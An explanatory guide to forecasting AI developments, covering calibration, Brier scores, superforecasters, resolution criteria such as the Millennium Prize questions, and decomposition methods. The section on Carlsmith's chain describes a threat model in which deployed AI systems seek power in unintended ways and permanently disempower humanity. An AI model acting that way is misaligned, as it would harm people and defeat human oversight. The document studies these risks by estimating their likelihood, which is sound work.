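# Forecasting AI developments: decomposition, base rates and AI-assisted research

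## What a probability forecast is and who makes them about AI

AI forecasting means putting probabilities and dates on future developments in artificial intelligence, such as what score the best model will reach on a test by December, how much revenue AI developers will earn, or when a machine will do most office work better than office workers. Its methods come largely from the older field of forecasting elections, wars and economic shocks, where researchers have spent about forty years finding out who predicts well and what those people do differently.

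A probability forecast, stated before anyone knows the outcome, is either a number from 0 to 100% for the chance that an event will happen or a probability distribution over the possible values of a quantity. The forecasting website Metaculus, in its *FAQ*, distinguishes binary questions, which resolve Yes or No and take a single number, from range questions, which ask for a number or a date and take a distribution.

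People usually report a probability distribution by giving a few of its points. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Summarising this as "experts expect AGI in 2050" leaves out the 26 years between the 25% and 75% points and the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century.

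Numerical probabilities are useful because people interpret words differently without noticing. Hickman, in *How Not To Predict The Future*, describes how Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts in the 1960s to turn the stock phrases of intelligence reports into percentages. "Probable" could mean 30% to one analyst and 80% to another. The Bay of Pigs invasion is an example with serious consequences. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, recount that in 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put its chances of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the phrase thought readers would take it as "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it to mean better odds than that.

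### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability forecast can't be proven wrong unless it was 0% or 100%. An event given a 70% chance, for example, should fail to happen three times in ten. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts, and the first thing to check is calibration, which is whether events given 70% happened about 70% of the time, events given 20% about 20% of the time, and so on. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* claims that the site's combined forecasts are calibrated in this sense.

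Calibration alone is cheap, though. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and is no use to anyone deciding about an umbrella. The standard remedy comes from weather forecasting too. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that rewards calibration and also rewards moving towards 0 or 100% when the forecaster has grounds to. In its usual modern form for yes/no questions:

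Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast that is completely confident in the wrong answer scores 1. Someone who forecasts 50% on every question scores 0.25 each time.

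The squaring has a useful consequence, which is that bluffing doesn't pay. Take a forecaster who believes, correctly, that each of a batch of events has a 70% chance. Saying 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% to look decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than shrugging at 50%. (Other scoring rules share this property but punish confident mistakes more or less harshly.)

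In Brier's own example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which distinguished wet periods from dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19. These scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". Halving them gives the modern version. Much of the research on political forecasting still uses the original scale, so two published Brier scores may differ by a factor of two only because their scales differ.

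### Where superforecasters come from

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about the most basic points, and he began collecting expert predictions that could later be checked. According to Journal of Accountancy, he gathered 82,361 predictions from 284 people over 20 years. He published the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes the specialists as "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". The book does not prove that talented amateurs beat experts, though people often cite it as proof. Hickman points out that this early study never compared the experts with the kind of amateur who later became famous.

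From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which it paid five teams to forecast world events, about 100 questions a year, and scored them by Brier score. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that it won in each of the four years. A US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, puts the project's improvement at about 70% over the plain average of a group of forecasters.

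Part of the method was to find the best forecasters. Each year the project took the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together. Mostly they didn't slide back towards the average the next year, as they should have if their success had been luck. About 70% kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and across all the volunteers one year's accuracy correlated with the next year's at 0.65. The superforecasters' precision was also meaningful, because their scores got significantly worse when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%, according to Mellers and colleagues.

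Training also helped, but less. A short online course in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6 to 11% a year, and letting ordinary volunteers discuss questions in teams improved it further. Mellers and colleagues write that more than half of the gain from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. This surprised the researchers, who had expected training to work by curing biases and elite teams by finding better information.

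It is unclear how far any of this applies to AI. The tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics and resolved within months or about a year, and in Tetlock's earlier study the experts' accuracy fell towards chance on forecasts five years out. A superforecaster who gives a date for AGI in the 2040s earned that title on different kinds of questions. But AI Impacts notes that the tournament's questions were varied, that people who did well on one kind tended to do well on others, and that none of the recommended habits is specific to politics.

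### The outside view and the inside view

One of those habits is taking the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases. The forecaster chooses a set of cases (the reference class), finds how often the event happened in them (the base rate), and starts from that figure. Someone whose earlier projects all finished just before the deadline should expect the next one, due in 30 days, to take about 30 days.

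The inside view is a forecast based on the details of the specific case. The same person expects to do 20% of the work each day, so they forecast finishing in five days.

The example is from LessWrong's *Inside Outside View*, which traces the terms to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo blamed the inside view for over-optimistic forecasts because it anchors people on their own plans and scenarios. Details still matter, as Kahneman shows in McKinsey Quarterly with the example of guessing a woman's height. The guesser starts from the average for women in the city, then adjusts on learning that her son is the starting center of a high school basketball team. Tetlock also advises starting with the outside view and then adjusting cautiously.

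There is some evidence that using comparison classes improves forecasts. Good Judgment volunteers who had taken the training recorded which techniques they used for each forecast. AI Impacts reports that forecasts using comparison classes averaged a Brier score of 0.17, against 0.26 for the next-best technique. However, the volunteers chose when to use each technique, and may well have used comparison classes on questions where good comparisons existed, which are probably easier.

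### Who makes forecasts about AI

Metaculus has the largest, or nearly the largest, public archive of individual forecasting questions about AI. Anyone can sign up and submit a probability. The site combines the submissions into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and ranks its users by accuracy. Users don't stake money on their answers, unlike on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders buy and sell contracts on events. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of $0.60 implies a 60% chance.

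The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is Tetlock, surveys people it has selected rather than anyone who wants to take part. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts since 2025 from over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the superforecasters come either from the IARPA tournament or from Good Judgment Inc, a company that runs open tournaments and certifies a few of the most accurate entrants. The experts were chosen for their standing in their fields, not for their forecasting accuracy. Surveys of AI researchers, such as the series Katja Grace leads, don't select for accuracy either. They ask people who publish in the field when they expect AI to reach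 various abilities.

In the annual AI Digest survey, anyone can submit forecasts for the year ahead. The 2025 edition drew 421 people, mostly through X and a newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior and reports that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, while three-quarters put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction above 10%. These views are relevant when interpreting how accurate the survey's median forecast turns out to be.

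The AI Futures Project helps write that survey. Its staff also enter their own forecasts, as its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs models on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and tracks the trends. METR independently evaluates AI systems, and its measurements settle many of the other groups' questions.

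### What they forecast, and why AI is hard

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do a task that the AI completes successfully half the time. A stricter version uses 80%. The time horizon is one of five kinds of quantity that recur often.

| Quantity | An example | Asked by | Latest figure given to forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Best result on SWE-Bench Verified, 500 real software problems, by the end of 2025 | AI Digest | 55%, later 71.7% |
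| Time horizon | Longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | FRI | 1.5 hours |
| Revenue | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | AI Digest | $4.7 billion |
| Adoption | Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2027 | FRI | 0.27% |
| Date of a milestone | Year in which most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | FRI | none |

The empty cell in the last row is the worst difficulty, because a milestone that has never happened has no record to count from. Political forecasters have a similar problem. Mellers and colleagues remark that analysts can't observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war and can only compare it with earlier civil wars, which are few and unlike one another. AGI has no earlier cases at all, so forecasters have to rely on other inventions or on trends in narrower abilities, and then argue about whether the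 comparison is valid.

AI can also advance enough while a survey is open to make the early answers outdated. FRI began collecting its time-horizon forecasts on April 20, 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. FRI reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Similarly, while AI Digest was gathering forecasts for 2025, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 had answered before the announcement, so the published median mixes forecasts made from two quite different starting points. The revenue figure in the table was also outdated, because it used OpenAI's numbers from August 2024.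 Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion.

Benchmarks can also become less useful to forecasters as AI improves. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes AI's capabilities as advancing faster than the ability to measure them. Forecasters see this as saturation, where scores flatten near the top of the scale even if models keep improving. The highest achievable score is often lower than it appears. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified are faulty, and in its own runs all the models combined had solved 87%. On METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, 0 means no improvement on the supplied code and 1 matches human experts. The best possible average is about 1.82, but some AI Digest respondents forecast higher scores, apparently without having checked the limit. Once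 scores flatten, a benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones, and forecasters have to switch to a harder test with a shorter history to extrapolate from.

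## Writing and reading a question so that it can be settled

"AI will soon be doing serious mathematics" isn't yet a forecast, because two people could watch the same events and still disagree about whether it came true. To turn it into a forecast, somebody has to choose a quantity, a source that will report it, a date, and a rule for what happens if the source fails or people disagree. Forecasters call these written rules resolution criteria, and resolving a question means settling it under them.

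*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of the questions FRI put to its LEAP panel, and the one on FrontierMath is a good example to follow. The quantity is the highest accuracy any AI model has achieved on the benchmark's first three tiers of problems. The dates are 1 January in 2026, 2028 and 2031, and the source is Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark. Most of the remaining rules cover things that could go wrong. If Epoch AI changes the problems, FRI will try to have someone test the models on the April 2025 version. If nobody has reported a score in the year before the date, perhaps because models already get over 90% and testers have lost interest, FRI will settle the question with at least three outside experts. If a model was trained on the problems, FRI may adjust its score or discard it.

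That is a lot of text for a number that was easy to define, and "human-level AI" is much harder to define. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere mentions a colleague who knows of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Even computing operations per dollar is hard to define, since the count depends on the numerical precision of each operation, and the dollars may come from a chip maker that invests in an AI company and gets the money back as chip orders. Sempere's group defined a "leading lab" as any lab that had, within the past two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. This definition works only if someone keeps good records of the largest runs.

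The effort of writing a question that can be settled pushes writers towards topics with tidy data. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier attempts to automate question writing relied on recurring sources such as weather and stock prices, which made the questions less varied and less useful. For fuzzy concepts, Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index. This takes more work, and forecasters can find it dull to answer five versions of the same question.

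### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. By mid-2025 only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved. That August and September, FRI asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the problems, or "substantially assist" in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

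According to Murphy and colleagues, a Yes requires "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found", either by AI or by humans who testify to substantial AI assistance. The assistance counts as substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians in the field agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without credible reports, the answer is No.

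Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and a coauthor of the LEAP paper, explained to the Forecasting Research Institute how he read this. He took "solved" to mean that CMI has accepted the solution, so he looked up CMI's own rules. The prize rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) set three main conditions:

- a qualifying outlet has published the solution;
- at least two years have passed since then;
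- the solution has won general acceptance among mathematicians, which CMI judges at its sole discretion.

The two-year wait is almost enough to settle the 2027 forecast. Someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and CMI would have had to approve it as soon as the wait ended. For the Poincaré conjecture, the gap between the two was seven years. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He called the discovery "super satisfying" because it let him forecast nearly zero and improve his Brier score. If the answer is No, a 2% forecast scores 0.0004 and a 10% forecast scores 0.01.

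The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10% for 2027. On Mayland's reading that's far too high, since a yes would have required publication within about four months of the survey. Many of the experts had therefore either missed the two-year rule or didn't think it applied. Many people with low forecasts cited the rule in their written explanations. People with high forecasts tended to interpret "substantially assist" broadly, as any meaningful speeding up of joint work between people and AI, although the criteria required more than that. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less. They disagreed partly about AI and partly about what the question meant.

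### Right about the question, wrong about the world

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. Two weeks later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". The institute did not declare the problem solved. It described the path to "rigorous human understanding" as arduous and defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation.

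On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will resolve No. On the day of the claim, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Alpöge had shared millions of lines of computer-checkable code but no formal paper. Even if a journal had published the proof that day, the two years would run until November 2028. If the question resolves No, Mayland's 2% forecast will get a nearly perfect score.

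Anyone who read "2% by 2027" in a chart as a forecast of what AI would be able to do was badly misled, because the proof arrived 13 months before the deadline. Mayland's 2030 figure is the one that reflects his view of the mathematics. Given CMI's two-year wait after publication, a 40% chance of acceptance by the end of 2030 implies at least a 40% chance that someone publishes a solution by the end of 2028. That is a much bolder forecast, and readers can find it only by working backwards through CMI's rules.

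Mayland's reading may also be wrong. FRI's criteria require a credible report by the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) that a solution has been found, and they don't mention a prize. CMI's December statement probably doesn't meet that requirement. But if CMI says more plainly during 2027 that a solution has been found, FRI could reasonably resolve the question Yes, and the 2% forecast would score 0.96, close to the worst possible. In Mayland's favour, CMI says on its website that it won't consider a proposed solution until all three conditions hold. The criteria would be clearer if they stated whether those conditions apply.

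The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, had already raised similar difficulties in September 2026. OpenAI announced an AI-assisted proof that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI says this settles the prize problem by establishing statements C and D of the official formulation. A fluid at rest needs an outside force to start moving, and the official formulation includes a term for that force. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the term out because they had assumed it made no difference. The result therefore counts under CMI's wording but doesn't answer the version most experts use. OpenAI also said it wouldn't claim the prize, which would complicate any question that depended on whether the prize was awarded.

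The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the paper as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. That fits FRI's wording, "substantially assist". It probably fails Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date from that question's 17 forecasters was December 2035. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), also on Metaculus, asked whether AI or people would solve the next problem first, and its community prediction stood at 38% at one point. The questions differ, so it would make no sense to average these numbers or to treat the gaps between them as disagreement about AI.

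A simple improvement would have been to ask two questions, one about when a computer-checked or generally accepted proof will exist and one about when CMI will recognise it. The first is about AI and the second is mostly about CMI.

### Checking the figures supplied with a question

Question writers usually supply background figures, which can be wrong or measure something different from what will decide the answer. FRI told its panel that self-driving cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. Once Mayland was sure what the question's terms meant, he went through FRI's calculation and checked whether it matched the way the question would resolve. The figure covers only Waymo, which publishes its trip numbers. The answer will also depend on Tesla, Uber, Lyft and any new entrants, which may be less open about theirs. He also checked whether the engineering body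 that defines "Level 4" automation tends to change its definitions.

The calculation also combines figures from different periods. Murphy and colleagues divide about 36,000 Waymo rides a day in April 2025 by 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day in 2024. The effect is small next to the growth people were forecasting, but a few months can matter for a fast-growing company.

A question about jobs had a worse error. FRI's table showed blue-collar employment in a sample of occupations rising from 4,069,200 in 2023 to 4,530,000 in 2024, an increase of 11%. The text underneath correctly gave the growth as 2.67%, and the 2024 total should have been 4,178,000. Anyone who redid the division would have noticed the mismatch, but a forecaster who only glanced at the totals could have started from a growth rate about four times the correct one.

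FRI asked what share of school hours American students would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools, but excluded all the answers from its analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation".

### Settlement problems in the 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey for 2025 was careful and looked only one year ahead, and an explanation was published for each result. Even so, Epoch AI's review describes problems with at least five of the survey's eleven questions.

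Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated its models' ability to persuade people as a "medium" risk, and AI Digest asked whether the rating would rise to "high" during 2025. The median forecast was 40%. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so there was no longer a rating to settle the question. AI Digest could have kept the question answerable by copying the 2023 definitions into it and naming outside judges to apply them, though that would have taken more work than checking OpenAI's website.

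The outdated revenue baseline distorted forecasts even when the reasoning behind them was sound. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the survey's $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, while tripling Epoch AI's later estimate of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Some respondents may also have missed that AI Digest wanted annualised revenue, the yearly rate at the end of 2025, rather than the total earned during the year. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant the annualised rate, two clearly meant the total, and 22 didn't make clear which they meant.

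A published result can change after people have started drawing conclusions from it. Epoch AI first published the 2025 result for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%, so the correction doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 percentage points to 12.6. The test's maintainers had also altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data, so it's unclear how well the December score compares with the one forecasters started from.

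The final RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the benchmark's seven machine-learning research tasks. The tasks' maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53, so the highest possible average on five of them ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Respondents thought they were forecasting the best AI's performance on the full set, but the result also depended on which models someone tested, and on which tasks.

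FrontierMath had a similar mismatch between evaluators. The starting figure of about 25% was OpenAI's measurement of its o3 model, but the result was based on Epoch AI's measurements, which put o3's best score nearer 18.7%. LEAP avoided this by taking both its baseline and its result from Epoch AI.

### How wording moves the answers

Wording can also change the forecasts themselves, even when two versions of a question mean nearly the same thing. The best-known example comes from Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the two definitions she used in 2016. She asked when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and also when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 for all tasks and 2138 for all occupations.

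An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be the earlier one, but it was 77 years later. Two possible explanations have little to do with knowledge of AI. Alexander's is that most of the researchers had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. The other is that the occupations question came at the end of a list of specific jobs, which may have led people to picture the hardest ones.

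The gap persisted in the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, where the median dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. A headline that gives only the 2047 date omits the much later date for occupations. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but its results were not yet out when AI Impacts published her account of the method. She keeps every version of the wording from one survey to the next because the answers are so sensitive to it. She also assigns people to versions at random, so differences between the groups' answers are unlikely to come from differences between the people.

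Careless reporting can change a question's meaning after people have answered it. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of its panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. Murphy and colleagues summarised the result as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, FRI reworded the summary. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* also objected that respondents could choose only from the three scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so anyone who expected less than that had no accurate option.

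### A short checklist

- Before forecasting, describe an event that would only just count as a Yes and one that would only just miss. If that's hard to do, the criteria are too vague.
- Find out who decides the answer, and read that body's own rules. Subtract any waiting period from the deadline to see when the event itself has to happen.
- Check the date and source of the baseline, and whether the same source will supply the result.
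- Look for what happens if the source disappears, the test changes or nobody measures anything. A default of No should lower the forecast.
- Give that risk a number. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a 10% chance of not counting even if it does, the forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.
- Ask someone else to explain the question aloud in their own words. Grace's team does this with test respondents before each survey.
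- When quoting a forecast, quote the criteria too.

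## Breaking a question into parts

Once forecasters know exactly what a question means, they often split it into smaller questions that are easier to answer. They estimate each part separately, then combine the estimates by a stated rule. This method, called decomposition, also makes a forecast easier to argue with, because other people can see which part they disagree about. Most decompositions take one of four forms.

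| Form | Rule for combining the parts | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Product of quantities | total = a × b × c | How much will AI companies earn? |
| Chain of conditions | P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) | Will several things all happen? |
| Sum over scenarios | P(X) = P(S1) × P(X given S1) + P(S2) × P(X given S2) + … | What happens to the economy if AI advances slowly, or quickly? |
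| Tree of early indicators | P(X) = P(C) × P(X given C) + P(not C) × P(X given not C), repeated at each branch | Which events in the next few years should change a long-range forecast? |

P(B given A) means the probability of B if A happens. The scenarios S1, S2 and so on must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility.

### A product: AI company revenue

People often call the product form a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for estimating unfamiliar quantities from rough guesses at their components. It is useful for making forecasts and for finding out later what went wrong with them.

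The revenue question in the AI Digest survey for 2025 is a good example. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, or 1.9 times as much. Treating revenue as a starting figure multiplied by growth shows how much the survey's outdated baseline could have mattered:

| | Starting revenue | Growth factor | Final revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $4.7 billion | 3.40 | $16.0 billion |
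| What happened | $6.4 billion | 4.75 | $30.4 billion |
| Size of the miss | 1.36-fold | 1.40-fold | 1.90-fold |

On this accounting, the old baseline and the underestimated growth contributed about equally to the error. Anyone could have fixed the baseline by searching for newer figures, but the growth was a real surprise.

However, this breakdown was made after the event, and the respondents didn't describe their reasoning this way. The numbers also fit another explanation. Because OpenAI's part of the baseline dated from August 2024, a careful respondent might have allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12. At 2.5 times a year, the middle of the range that many respondents expected, $4.7 billion becomes about $6.4 billion by December 2024 and $16 billion by December 2025. That respondent made no mistake about the baseline, and the whole 1.9-fold miss came from underestimating growth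 (4.75 ÷ 2.5 = 1.9). The median is consistent with both explanations. Forecasters who want to learn from their errors should therefore record their estimate of each part when they make the forecast, as well as the final answer.

When a forecast multiplies several estimates together, their errors multiply too. Suppose each of three factors is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If all three err in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 3.4. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the typical error is a factor of about 2. Compute-based models of AI timelines also multiply estimates together, but they use more than three factors.

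### A chain: Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe

A chain multiplies probabilities, and each one assumes that all the earlier steps have already happened. The best-known chain in AI forecasting comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that people have lost control of will permanently disempower humanity and so destroy its long-term potential. He broke this into six premises:

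0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

Other people have since put their own numbers into the same chain. Good Judgment asked superforecasters to do so, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their combined figures from May 2023. Hickman, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, also published a set.

| Premise, each assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Hickman |
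|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Building versions that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 80% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 60% |
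| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 80% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 16.1% |

The chain shows where forecasters disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42% against 21%), but gave the last three a much lower one (0.5% against 25%). So they mostly accepted that people would build dangerous systems but doubted that the danger would get out of control. Arguing about when powerful AI will arrive would not help settle this. Carlsmith also regards the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, so part of the gap isn't about forecasting.

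The chain is much worse at producing a precise number. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Adding just ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the result from 5% to 12%.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to over 10%. His later explanation, which Hickman quotes, started with a check on the arithmetic. He had given a 65% chance that the relevant systems would exist, so a 5% chance of catastrophe implied a chance of only about 8% once they did exist (0.051 ÷ 0.65). He was therefore predicting that if he saw a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% sure that things would be fine. He decided that he wouldn't be. Anyone can run the same check on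 a chain of probabilities by dividing the final estimate by the probabilities of the early steps and asking whether the result is believable on its own.

### Do long chains push the answer down?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that splitting an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, five steps at 80% each give 0.8⁵ = 33%, while five steps at 95% give 77%. A forecaster who is wary of overconfidence may well write 80% where 95% is right. This feels modest at each step, but it cuts the final estimate by more than half.

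In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses an example from the 2016 US election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each one 50%. The product is 1.6%, and Silver's forecast was 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's numbers.

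Yudkowsky blames three mistakes:

- People multiply the probabilities they hold now, when they should imagine a world where the earlier stages have already happened and ask what else would be true in it.
- They treat a stage as necessary when there are other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so adding stages keeps lowering the answer. A sceptic has a motive to add more.

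A made-up example illustrates the difficulty of imagining earlier successes. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages. There is a 10% chance that the candidate is strong and passes each stage with 90% probability, and a 90% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with 45% probability. The chance of passing any single stage, considered alone, is 49.5%, and multiplying that figure across all six stages gives 1.5%. The correct chance of passing all six is 6.1%, because the candidate's strength affects every stage. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong, and has a 59% chance of passing both of the last two.

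Silver's 2% wasn't necessarily a bad forecast. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more careful statement of the idea, accepts that giving Trump a low chance of the nomination may have been reasonable in advance, since his win surprised many people. The more likely error was claiming that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage.

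Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long chain to estimate the chance that cryonics works, meaning that a person frozen after death is later revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had said so in a footnote. He had also wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up, so he wasn't a motivated sceptic. He conceded that it is hard to absorb several imagined surprises at once, and that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. He later corrected this.

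The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* shows how much a bad split can distort an estimate. If a claim's true probability is 90% and someone divides it into 24 steps, they must give each step a probability of 99.6% to get the right product. At 95% per step, they get 29%. A commenter replies that the chain formula is still true, and that the errors are poor conditioning and treating optional stages as required. This seems right, and it makes "fallacy" a poor name for a valid rule that people find hard to apply.

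Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He warned that people may not fully update on earlier premises, and that adding premises tends to lower the answer. He also noted that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. But using very few premises can hide necessary steps, he pointed out. His three-premise version gave 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, again about 5%. The match is only weak reassurance, because he deliberately made the two versions agree.

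The superforecasters' overall probability that all six premises are true was 1%, about five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their median answers. The critics would predict such a gap, but it doesn't settle the question. A product of medians can differ from the group's median answer even if everybody multiplies perfectly, because the person with the median view on one premise may have an unusual view on the next.

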